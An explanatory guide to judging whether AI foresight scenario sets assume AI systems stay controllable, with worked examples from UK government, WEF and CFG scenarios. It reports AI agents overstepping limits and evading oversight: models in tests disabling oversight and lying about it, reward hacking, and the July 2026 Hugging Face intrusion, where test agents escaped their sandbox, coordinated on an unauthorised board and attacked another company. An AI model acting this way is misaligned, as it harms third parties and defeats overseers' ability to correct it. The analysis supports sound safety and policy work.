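# How to Tell Whether a Foresight Document Assumes AI Will Stay Controllable

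## What it means to assume that AI stays controllable

Foresight documents are reports that describe possible futures to help readers plan. Government foresight units write them for ministers and senior officials, international bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development write them for member states, and consultancies write them for company boards. They commonly look between five and thirty years ahead. Many recent ones concern artificial intelligence (AI), including what it will do to jobs, which countries will lead, and who will own the most capable systems.

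A foresight document usually presents its futures as a scenario set, a group of contrasting futures for the reader to consider together. Its authors choose one or more factors they consider important and unsettled, and vary them across the scenarios. Each of these factors is called an axis, or critical uncertainty.

A scenario describes a future that could come about and that planners would do well to think through, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a range, that can later be checked against events. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes three paths for AI progress up to 2030: it may slow or stall, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. The report's summary calls all three plausible and gives no odds, which makes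 them scenarios rather than forecasts. Scenarios are judged by their plausibility, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) describes as a prevalent measure of uncertainty where risks are still emerging.

Scenarios have no probabilities attached, so readers cannot score them afterwards like forecasts, but they can check what varies across a set of scenarios and what stays fixed. If the speed of AI progress differs between four scenarios, the authors regard it as an open question. If something is the same in all four, a planner who relies on the set will prepare for nothing else, whether or not the authors meant to rule out the alternatives. People's continued ability to control AI systems can be one of the things that stay the same in every scenario.

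### The premise and its two parts

The controllability premise is the assumption that either AI systems will do what their operators intend (alignment), or people can correct them when they do not (control). Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. The definition in the previous edition of their report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also included the ability to exercise oversight.

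According to Uuk and colleagues, a system perfectly aligned with its developer's aims will stay controllable, but an unaligned one might also be controllable if the safety measures around it are good enough. So the premise that AI stays controllable fails only if alignment and safety measures both fail. An author who expects alignment research to fall short can still assume control by trusting monitors and off-switches, as can one who doubts that anyone could stop a very capable system but trusts its training.

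Treating misalignment and failed correction as independent may make the premise that AI stays controllable look safer than it is. Suppose an author gives each a one in ten chance. The chance that both happen is one in a hundred only if they are independent, and there are reasons to think they are not. Bengio and colleagues write that a misaligned system might conceal what it does or resist shutdown in order to keep pursuing its goal, in which case the misalignment itself undermines control. Uuk and colleagues add that whether safety measures are enough depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any measures could be enough for highly capable systems.

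Assuming that AI stays controllable means assuming that the people who develop and run a system can control it, even if its users cannot. A chatbot that refuses a customer's request because its developer trained it to do so is under control in this sense.

### Misalignment, misuse, oversight failure and loss of control

An invented example helps distinguish these four terms. A national benefits office lets AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, decide and pay claims.

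Misuse is harm that people cause with an AI system that does what they want. For example, a corrupt official tells the agents to pay benefits to people who do not exist, and the agents carry out the order correctly. Bengio and colleagues call this malicious use, the use of an AI system to cause harm on purpose. Even severe misuse is consistent with the assumption that AI stays controllable, because the system did what the person in charge of it wanted.

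An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or operators did not intend. For example, if managers reward AI agents for keeping a queue of claims short, the agents may learn to close difficult claims without reading them. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. The narrower definition better fits the assumption that AI stays controllable, because a system can violate a community's values while fully obeying its operator.

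Ordinary training can produce misalignment. Developers may train a system on a goal that only approximates the one they intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A plain error, such as an agent misreading a date of birth, is a malfunction but not misalignment, because the agent is not pursuing a wrong goal.

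An oversight failure occurs when the people responsible for supervising an AI system do not notice what it does, or cannot stop it. In the benefits office, auditors sample closed claims for months without seeing the pattern. This failure may end as soon as somebody reads the right log file. Loss of control goes further. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In the benefits office, the agents now run on machines that the office cannot reach, and nobody can halt or replace them.

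Bengio and colleagues mostly discuss active loss of control, in which an AI system's behaviour undermines human control. They also name a passive form, in which control erodes because people come to rely on AI for too many decisions. The 2025 edition describes decisions so opaque, complex or fast that meaningful oversight is no longer possible or worthwhile. For example, a benefits office that let its last caseworker go years ago may be unable to overrule its AI agents, even if the agents never resisted control. The passive form is easy to overlook in a scenario because no single event marks it.

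Other bodies define loss of control differently. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses the term for risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That wording does not require the loss to be lasting. The research organisation RAND's definition, which appears in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), applies when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous system and unintended, possibly catastrophic consequences follow. Under this definition, a bad enough oversight failure would already count as a loss of control.

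*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that the literature often fails to establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose control through disruption from AI alone, without any AI system gaining control. This definition helps in thinking about what a society stands to lose, but it is less helpful for finding the controllability premise, which is about control over AI systems. A society could lose control in the paper's sense through a wave of AI-assisted fraud, even if every system involved obeyed its user. An author who writes that a scenario "covers loss of control" may mean either thing, so the reader has to find out which.

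### Four ways to treat controllability

Suppose that a ministry publishes a scenario set on welfare in 2040, in which AI agents decide most claims. Its authors can treat controllability in any of four ways, each with an invented example:

- They vary it between scenarios: "In two of our four futures officials can overrule the agents, and in the other two the agents work around every correction."
- They state it as a premise: "We assume throughout that officials can correct or switch off any agent, since the law already requires a manual override."
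- They exclude the question in a scope note: "Whether AI systems will remain under human control lies outside this study."
- They say nothing about it while their conclusions depend on it: "By 2040 agents will settle nearly all claims, so the ministry should start moving its 30,000 caseworkers to other duties."

Only the silent case contains an unstated premise, meaning one that the conclusions depend on but the document neither states nor defends. The advice about the caseworkers is good only if the agents keep deciding claims as the ministry wants, or if someone who can correct them stays on, and the document states neither condition.

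Conclusions may depend on controllability just as heavily when a document states the premise or puts the question out of scope, but the reader then knows about the premise and can ask what would change if it were false. Silence alone is weak evidence that a document assumes control. A scenario set about software that suggests school timetables may never mention control because none of its conclusions depend on it. Telling that kind of silence from an assumption takes a separate test.

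Assuming that AI stays controllable is not a fault. The policy institute Chatham House recommends that everyone involved in AI policy not shy away from assumptions, since anticipatory governance relies on them, but flag them and offer a way to consider their consequences and the case against them. For example, if officials know that a government action will succeed only if AI performance keeps growing linearly, they can work out what harm the policy might do if performance flattened. The ministry could likewise work out what harm would follow if it moved all its caseworkers and the agents then stopped responding to correction.

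### Why the premise is in dispute in 2026

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible for one of two reasons. Some doubters may expect AI systems never to develop the necessary capabilities. The premise then holds by default, because a system too weak to evade correction stays correctable. Others may expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. This supports the control part of the premise without requiring confidence in alignment. There was some evidence for the monitoring argument when Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. In laboratory settings, models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done, but models that behaved this way typically made basic failures or got caught. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI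 systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

Foresight documents are about future AI systems, for which evidence is limited. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and propensities would scale up to a risk of loss of control. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Someone writing in 2026 about 2040 is therefore making an assumption about systems that nobody has built, based on tests that have become harder to trust.

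In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking skill inside isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Some of the tasks may have had no known solution. Agents that got stuck circumvented the isolation, reached the internet and searched for the answers on other companies' machines. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* puts the number of agents on the board at roughly 1,200, of which around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but the attack continued. OpenAI describes the episode as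 a "warning shot" in which agents took dangerous actions that no human directed.

The supervision had gaps well before the break-in. By OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first message on 12 May, and later that month an internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Their repairs happened to wipe it, but the agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI began to stop the evaluation runs only after an alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

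The Hugging Face intrusion combined misalignment with oversight failure, so both parts of the premise failed at the same time. It was not misuse, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Nor was it loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI stopped the runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible. It might still count as "bounded" loss of control, a term that Stix and colleagues (2025), whose scale Uuk and colleagues summarise, use for episodes that are severe but do not persist. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the failure was one of alignment as much as of security.

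Experts draw different lessons from the July break-in. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media in *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the incident was less about models "going rogue" than about the infrastructure and controls around them. He argues that security boundaries belong outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot override them. If he is right, better engineering can restore control, and the assumption that AI stays controllable can hold even if agents are substantially misaligned. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports the opposing view of researchers who expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The article draws on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk,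 Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining how the agents had behaved. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, had already documented 44 incidents of this kind in May 2026, in which agents inside AI companies acted against their users' intentions.

The 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues gives a more cautious picture. They drew on published threat models for eight properties that could help a system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and examined 19 empirical studies of them. Three of the authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. The team judged six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", the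 phrase they also use for loss of control as a whole. They judged autonomous replication speculative because the two studies of it had conflicting results. They judged situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible, although more lenient scoring would reverse that verdict. No study received the top rating for whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

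"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. Uuk and colleagues attribute the low grade mainly to artificial test conditions rather than negative findings, so an author who cites the review as proof that AI will stay controllable has misread it. The review does show that there was little firm experimental evidence for the opposite claim. Its studies covered systems up to mid-2025, which leaves out the Hugging Face incident in July. That incident bears on one of the review's doubts, which is whether reward hacking, in which a system scores well by an unintended shortcut, would emerge without special laboratory conditions. OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary driver of the incident. However, the incident is a single case at one company, and it arose in a hacking test under reduced safeguards, conditions that differ from ordinary use.

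The review also helps little with whether strict guardrails could contain near-future models, which is the question Brandwine and the researchers in the Axios article disagree on. Uuk and colleagues chose to ask instead whether those models will have dangerous capabilities.

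## Recording what the document covers and what its scenarios vary

The first step in finding out whether a foresight document assumes that AI will stay controllable is to record five things: its date, its horizon year (the last year its scenarios describe), its audience, its scope note, and the most capable AI in any of its scenarios. The second step is to list what the scenarios vary. Recording the five items is mostly clerical, but listing what varies is harder because the names of the axes, the figures and the final set of scenarios can each give a wrong idea of what the authors considered.

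### The document record

The date to record is the one on which the authors stopped gathering evidence, which may be well before publication. The Government Office for Science, which does foresight work for the British government, prepared its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) in 2023 to feed into that November's AI Safety Summit. It dated the cover January 2024 and published the scenarios in April 2025. A gap that long matters because AI capabilities change quickly. The office's successor report, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks frontier models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. If a document published in 2025 never mentions AI agents, its authors may have finished it before agents were much use.

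The record should include the horizon year and any later year that the document covers more briefly, because authors can assume that AI stays controllable up to the first date but doubt it afterwards. The office's 2026 scenarios describe 2030, and each ends with a short outlook to 2040. In the scenario called "Transformation Economy", AI systems in 2030 generally act as intended. The outlook adds that complete automation of AI research could bring sudden jumps in capability, after which people might find it increasingly difficult to keep systems aligned with their operators' intentions.

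A document's audience shows which decisions would go wrong if AI did not stay controllable. A company that buys AI from a supplier may regard control as the supplier's responsibility. A government cannot hand that responsibility to anyone else, so failing to discuss control is a more serious omission in a paper for ministers than in one for a retailer's board.

The scope note can change what a scenario means. The Government Office for Science leaves new interventions by the UK government out of both its sets of scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against them. A scenario in which AI escapes control therefore shows what might happen if the government took no new action. In 2023 the office also deliberately avoided largely benign scenarios, so the number of bad outcomes in that set doesn't show how likely the office thought they were. In 2026 it ruled estimates of likelihood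 out of scope.

The most capable AI in a document's scenarios is the most important of the five items to record, because it determines whether the document needs to discuss control. If that AI is a chatbot that drafts letters for a housing office, a clerk can read a bad letter and throw it away. The document's conclusions would probably hold even if it never discussed control. If the AI instead outperforms expert humans at nearly every cognitive task and runs whole projects from start to finish, the clerk can no longer tell a bad result from a good one. Correction then depends on something else, such as training that worked or monitoring that the system cannot evade. If the document mentions nothing of the kind, its conclusions are missing a step.

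The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, offers a usable, though not sharp, boundary between these cases. It defines alignment for advanced systems by reference to capability levels at which humans can no longer give accurate feedback. A document that covers only systems below that level can often omit control without harm, but the reader should expect a view on control if it covers systems near or above that level.

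The capability entry should also include how long the AI works unattended and what it has access to. In the middle range of the office's 2026 scenarios, an agent completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month, so it can do a lot before anyone checks on it. The entry should use the document's description of capability rather than its label, because even the lowest capability score in the 2026 set means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. "Slow Burn", a scenario in which progress slows, has AI that outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, the skills an agent would need to get out of a test environment.

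Some documents never state how capable their AI is. The scenarios in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025), for example, concern how widely businesses use technology. The closest thing to a measure of AI is the share of business tasks performed by technology, which starts at 22%. The right entry for such a document is "not stated", followed by the text's strongest wording about AI capability, here a mention of AI agents and autonomous systems.

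| Scenario set | Dates | Horizon | Written for | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | Prepared 2023, published April 2025 | 2030 | Government departments and AI policy experts | Early general AI that improves itself and can set its own goals |
| Centre for Future Generations | Content to April 2025, published July 2025 | Up to 2032 | Policymakers | Artificial superintelligence |
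| World Economic Forum | Survey July–August 2025, published December 2025 | 2030 | Business leaders | Not stated; AI agents and autonomous systems |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Evidence to early 2026, published June 2026 | 2030, with outlooks to 2040 | Policymakers, specialist or not | Systems that outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

### Two axes and four scenarios

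The simplest scenario sets have two axes, each with two contrasting outcomes. The four possible combinations of outcomes each get a name and a story. Anything that is not an axis either follows from the axes or stays the same in all four stories.

The World Economic Forum built its four futures by combining two axes. One is the geopolitical context, from stable and rules-based to volatile and fragmented. The other is technology adoption, from fast and widespread to slow and concentrated. In a stable world, fast adoption gives "Digitalized Order" and slow adoption gives "Cautious Stability". In a volatile world, fast adoption gives "Tech-based Survival" and slow adoption gives "Geotech Spheres".

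The Forum's axes come from a survey. In the summer of 2025, it asked 25 chief strategy officers which trends would most affect multinational companies. Eighteen (72%) chose the commercialisation of AI and emerging technologies, and thirteen (52%) chose geoeconomic fragmentation. *The new economy will not be 'back to normal'. Here is why* (Karunska and Khachatryan, 2025) presents the four futures as an exploration of those two trends. The published results list nine trends, including inflation, talent shortages and decarbonisation. None concerns whether AI systems will do what companies want, so that question could hardly have ranked first.

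A document whose scenarios vary only in AI adoption and geopolitics is more likely to assume that AI will stay controllable. Adoption is how much people use AI, and geopolitics is how the countries that use it get along. A planner can work through all four combinations without considering a system that works against the company that installed it. The Forum's scenarios do include AI-related dangers, but these are chiefly misuse, cyberattacks, lost jobs and overpriced shares.

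The cue is stronger when a document uses its scenarios to support advice that is supposed to hold in all of them. The World Economic Forum lists nine potential "no-regret" moves that could help a business whichever future emerges, including investing in adopting and scaling emerging technologies such as AI, autonomous systems and robotics. The Forum based the list on workshops, consultations and its analysis of the four scenarios, which differ in adoption and geopolitics. A company that scaled up autonomous systems and then found that it could not correct them would regret the investment.

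However, the same piece of advice tells companies to invest in technology governance, which might include ways of correcting AI, and the foreword names safety among the urgent questions that new technology raises. The capability entry is also "not stated", and if the Forum has in mind little more than the tools of 2025, its conclusions may depend only slightly on controllability. The axes alone don't show how much the conclusions depend on it.

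An adoption axis can also vary controllability, so it helps to check why adoption is slow. This would be the case if, for example, companies held back because their agents kept overriding instructions. Disobedient systems are not the reason in the Forum's slow-adoption scenarios. In "Cautious Stability", most businesses lack skills, infrastructure or readiness. In "Geotech Spheres", the public has lost trust in technology, and many companies lack the money and know-how to automate. In the UK's "Slow Burn", by comparison, safety constraints are among the reasons organisations limit their AI's autonomy.

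Consultancies work with similar axes. The Forum produced *Global Economic Futures: Competitiveness in 2030* with the consultancy Accenture in 2025, and according to Shine and Karunska (2025) its four scenarios vary geopolitical volatility and regulatory stringency. The cue is much weaker here because the paper is about competitiveness in general, and its conclusions may not depend on AI at all. But readers of AI scenarios can easily misread a regulatory axis like this one. How strict the rules are is a separate question from whether AI systems behave as the rules require. A set of scenarios can range from light to heavy regulation and still assume throughout that AI is controllable.

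### Many factors and fewer scenarios

Authors who think five or six factors matter need more than two axes, so they often turn to morphological analysis, in which they list the possible outcomes of every factor, form all the combinations, and delete the inconsistent ones. If each factor has two outcomes, *n* factors give 2ⁿ combinations. Two factors give 4, five give 32, and nine give 512. No planner will read 32 scenarios, so most of the work is deleting combinations.

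The Government Office for Science did this in four stages in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts:

1. Desk research and workshops produced 27 sub-uncertainties, which the team grouped into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.
2. The team gave each of the five an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. It admitted that this was unrealistically binary and put the detail back later.
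3. The extremes gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every outcome on the other axes and deleted the combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".
4. The team wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

A single judgement at the third stage can remove many combinations. Five axes make ten pairs, and each pair has four pairings of outcomes, so there are 40 pairings to judge. Suppose the team decided that high capability could not go with low use. The other three axes could still vary, so this decision would remove 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations. (The example is invented, but the office acknowledges a similar assumption in 2026, when it lists among the limitations of its scenarios that they generally have higher capability driving higher adoption.)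 A few decisions of this size are enough to get from 32 combinations to 13.

The question of control can drop out when the factors are chosen, when combinations are deleted, or when experts vote. A reader who sees only the five finished scenarios cannot tell at which stage it dropped out. In the 2023 set, it survived the choice of factors, since "Safety" was one of the five factors and controllability was the first of its sub-uncertainties.

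### An axis under a misleading name

For the 2026 edition, the office reviewed its five uncertainties and broadly kept them, but it separated labour displacement from adoption and renamed several. The resulting six are capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation.

The Government Office for Science has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its list of uncertainties. The new heading still covers control, though a reader could miss this from the contents page alone. Under it, the office asks whether AI will remain controllable and act as intended, and how effectively malicious actors will exploit it. The sub-uncertainties are alignment, control, interpretability (how far people can understand a system's reasoning) and malicious use. One sentence in the method chapter still uses the axis's old name.

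The axis has become more explicit about control. In 2023, the bad end of "Safety" was a world where safety work lags behind AI development, companies deploy systems before evaluating them fully, and AI runs some critical systems because usefulness took priority over safety. That description doesn't include a loss of control, although one could happen in such a world. At the bad end of "Security" in 2026, AI systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control.

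The new axis does have a drawback for anyone looking for the controllability premise. Misuse was part of "Level and distribution of use" in 2023 and is now part of "Security", so one score covers both people who misuse obedient systems and systems that do not obey. These are the scores, on scales from 1 to 5 where a higher number for security means a safer world:

| Scenario (2026) | Capability | Security | Adoption | Global cooperation |
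|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

"Slow Burn" and "Transformation Economy" both score 4 for security, but for different reasons. In "Slow Burn", AI systems still act unexpectedly, with agents sometimes deleting emails or documents, but the consequences have been limited. In "Transformation Economy", systems generally act as intended, but serious misuse persists and the score stays below 5. Only the text under the score shows which aspect of security has changed.

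A reader who looks only under "Security" would miss some of what matters for control. The passage on labour displacement in "Transformation Economy" describes people who keep final approval of strategic decisions but override AI less and less, so human influence gradually erodes. This is close to the passive form of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

The table also shows how the set pairs capability with security. Control varies across the scenarios, since security covers the whole scale and "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have equal capability but quite different security. But where capability is 3, security is 4 or 5, and where capability is 5, security is 1. A department that planned only for the middle of the capability range would therefore consider only AI that mostly behaves, and one that planned only for the top would never consider a superhuman system that people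 can correct. This isn't a criticism of the set, which the office intends to be used as a whole, but it is a reason to check the pairings again when someone uses only part of it.

The Department of Health and Social Care did borrow part of it to test health and care policy, in a case study that the Government Office for Science includes in the 2026 report. The department treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption instead of a variable, because it saw the strategic question as how the UK would deploy, govern and capture value from advanced AI. It also reinterpreted the uncertainties it kept. Access became the capacity to deploy AI at scale. Adoption came to mean how deeply AI would be adopted, and whether the UK would build its own capability or get locked into a supplier's platform. Global cooperation became a choice between building and buying, and security became the question of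 whether governance frameworks can manage risk without limiting competitiveness.

So the department fixed capability at a high level and reworded the one axis that had covered control. The new wording allows for governance that fails, but it describes a trade-off between managing risk and staying competitive, and no longer covers whether the systems will accept correction. This combination is more worrying than the Forum's because the department assumes advanced AI and the Forum does not. In the department's favour, it kept three of the five scenarios, including "Take-Off", in which misaligned systems pose severe risks, so the document may well still address control there.

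### What a figure can hide

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five scenarios in July 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) introduces them with a figure that plots the speed of AI progress on the vertical axis and the concentration of AI development on the horizontal axis. The project's web page, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, describes these as the "two key variables" on which the scenarios rest. A reader who stopped there would record that the scenarios vary only speed and concentration and do not address control.

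The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios quite differently, starting with 25 parameters and narrowing them to nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. One of the nine is "scalable alignment", which holds if someone has found a method that robustly makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even at capability levels where people can no longer judge the systems' work. It was included because misaligned advanced AI would be "an existentially dangerous event". In one of the scenario set's endings, "Loss of Control", AI systems try to consolidate power.

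The figure was meant to help readers find their way around, and Özcan and colleagues warn that its dimensions are not precisely defined and its positions are approximate. Still, a reviewer who classifies scenario sets by their figures would put this one in the wrong group. The list of parameters is the part to copy into the notes.

That list also has a gap, because it includes a parameter for the alignment part of the controllability premise but none for the correction part. An author who relied on correction alone would have nowhere to record that assumption. The other eight parameters concern useful agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, the American lead over China, a clear front-runner, open-weight models (which anyone can download), US–China rivalry, and an international safety agreement.

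### How deletion can remove a variable

CFG gave each of its nine parameters a value of 1 (yes) or 0 (no), which makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then discarded pairs and triplets of parameter values that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It publishes four such deletions. The last column below is calculated from those rules.

| Deleted combination | CFG's reason | Combinations left |
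|---|---|---|
| No scalable alignment, no automated AI research | Alignment is less critical if AI does not speed up its own development | 384 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China, no international agreement | The three cannot hold together at present | 336 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Plausible, but futures with misuse are more relevant to policy | 252 |
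| US–China arms race, no automated AI research | Governments would probably not race without such rapid gains | 210 |

The first deletion removes a quarter of the combinations, because it rules out one of the four possible pairings of two parameters. The second removes one in eight of what is left, and the third another quarter. The fourth overlaps with the first and removes one in six. (In the third rule the printed code seems to be the reverse of the reason, since CFG writes that it left out open models *without* misuse but gives the value for guardrails that fail. The count is the same either way.)

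Of the 210 remaining futures, 168 have automated AI research, which CFG defines as AI agents being able to make the whole research process at least three times faster. Of these, 84 have scalable alignment and 84 do not. The other 42, where progress is slower, all have scalable alignment, because the first deletion removed the slower futures without it. Alignment began as an open question, but it no longer varies among the slower futures.

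CFG's reason was that without automated research AI systems are less likely to become highly capable and agentic, which lowers the relative risk from misalignment and makes alignment "a less critical concern". But the deletion goes further than treating alignment as less important, because it removes every slow-progress future in which the alignment problem remains unsolved. Taken literally, this means that in all the remaining slow-progress futures somebody has worked out how to align systems too advanced for people to judge, even though such systems are less likely to exist there. CFG is unlikely to have meant this. It more likely decided that the parameter made no difference in these futures and kept one value for tidiness. But a planner who works from the combinations can't tell whether alignment has been solved in these futures or is just no longer tracked.

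The reason is a good one for very weak systems, but CFG treats useful agents as a separate parameter. In half of the 42 slow-progress combinations, AI agents reliably do well-demarcated tasks that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs, at roughly human level. Such agents could handle benefit claims or run parts of a hospital's administration, and they could pursue the wrong goal while doing it. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion needed hacking skill and a way to coordinate, but they didn't need to speed up AI research.

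CFG's rule would probably exclude "Open Frontier", one of the scenarios in the UK set of 2026. It has the lowest capability score in the set, and AI there accelerates AI research without fully automating it. Operators still lose control of some systems through misalignment, sabotage or failures that cascade between agents. The rogue systems gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. The comparison is inexact because the Government Office for Science does not give the size of the acceleration, and CFG's definition would count a threefold speed-up as automated research. If the acceleration is smaller, the two teams of experts made different reasoned judgements, not measurements, about this kind of future: one found it plausible and the other removed it at the first step.

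The treatment of alignment in "The Plateau", CFG's slow-progress narrative by Özcan and colleagues, fits the deletion fairly well. AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them, a mild kind of misalignment that makes AI less useful and is one of the things holding progress back. One version of this future turns dangerous, but people cause the danger. A research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model, and hackers use the results.

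Alignment could also drop out at a later stage. After the deletions, the Centre for Future Generations grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives and checked whether changing a single parameter within a group would alter what the scenario meant for decisions. If not, it did not make the variation a separate scenario. It gives scalable alignment as an example of a parameter it checked this way, within a narrative about US-China rivalry. The Centre acknowledges that the grouping lost some nuanced variations.

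CFG's set of scenarios as a whole plainly does not assume that AI will stay controllable. But one part of a set can hold that premise while another leaves it open, and a policymaker who believes in slow progress may read only the slow part. The notes should therefore have a line for each scenario, with the level of capability in one column and the state of control in the next, as in the table of UK scores. Where the authors publish their deletions, the notes should also include those that involve control, with the reason copied word for word. "Implausible" means that the authors considered a future and rejected it, while "less critical" or "irrelevant" means that they may think it could happen but left it out.

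## Checking whether AI is described only as a tool

The list of what varies across a set of scenarios shows which questions the set leaves open. A second check is to read the sentences that describe AI at work and see whether any allows for a system that does something its operator does not want. Often none does, because the writers think of AI as a tool.

### The instrumental view of technology

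In the philosophy of technology, the instrumental view holds that a technology is a neutral means to ends that people choose. A person can use a hammer to build a shed or to break a window. On this view, a society that wants better outcomes should focus on users by training them, regulating them and punishing those who do harm.

Someone who holds the instrumental view can blame a bad outcome on a user who meant harm, a user who was careless or unskilled, or a defective tool. None of these explanations fits the AI agents in the benefits office that closed difficult claims unread to keep the queue short. Nobody meant harm. The managers could perhaps have chosen a better target, but the agents were not broken, since they did very well at what they had learned to do. To describe the case properly, a writer has to say that the agents were pursuing a goal, which a neutral instrument doesn't do.

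Many philosophers reject the idea that technology is neutral, usually because designers build values into things, as when a city puts armrests on a bench so that nobody can sleep on it. This objection is of little help here because an author who accepts it, for example by warning about biased hiring software, may still assume that employers can control the software.

### Sorting the sentences

The procedure has four steps:

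1. Copy out every sentence about what AI does, what people do with it, or what happens because of it. Note which scenario each one comes from.
2. If a sentence does not name whoever acts, rewrite it so that it does, using the surrounding text. If the text gives no answer, mark the actor as hidden.
3. Sort the sentences by the role that AI has in them. AI is an *instrument* when somebody else acts by means of it ("firms use AI to screen applicants"). It is an *obedient actor* when it is the subject and does its job ("agents process claims"). It is a *departing actor* when it does, or might do, something against its instructions or its operator's intentions ("agents reopen claims that they were told to leave alone").
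4. Count each role separately for each scenario.

The hard part is telling obedient actors from departing ones. An actor is obedient if the sentence could be true of a system that does only what its operator wants, however independent the actor sounds. Sentences that mention disobedience only to deny it, such as "The agents never exceed their instructions", belong with the departing actors, with a note. They show that the author has considered the possibility, and they may be where the document states its premise.

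Here are ten invented sentences from a scenario about a container port in 2035:

| | Sentence | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shipping lines use AI to plan their routes. | Instrument |
| 2 | With AI, the port handles a third more containers than in 2026. | Instrument |
| 3 | Smugglers use AI to forge cargo papers. | Instrument |
| 4 | Agents book berths and negotiate fees. | Obedient actor |
| 5 | The scheduling agent learns from every delay and decides which ships to unload first. | Obedient actor |
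| 6 | One agent misreads a label and sends frozen food to the wrong quay. | Obedient actor (error) |
| 7 | Customs declarations are checked within seconds. | Hidden |
| 8 | Automation of the night shift is complete by 2033. | Hidden |
| 9 | Human oversight is maintained throughout. | Hidden |
| 10 | Some agents hold ships back to protect their own punctuality scores. | Departing actor |

The first count is three instruments, three obedient actors, one departing actor and three hidden. Sentence 3 is about a crime, but the AI does what the smugglers want. Sentence 6 describes a malfunction, but another reader might reasonably call it a departure, so the codebook needs a rule for errors.

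Some sentences hide the actor. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026), a study of the language of research on AI in higher education, discusses two constructions that do this. A passive verb lets the writer leave out the actor, and an abstract noun such as "governance" or "verification" turns something people do into a thing. Suppose the surrounding text shows that agents check the customs declarations and that the port's managers automated the night shift. Sentence 7 then has an obedient actor and sentence 8 has an instrument, so the count is four, four, one and one.

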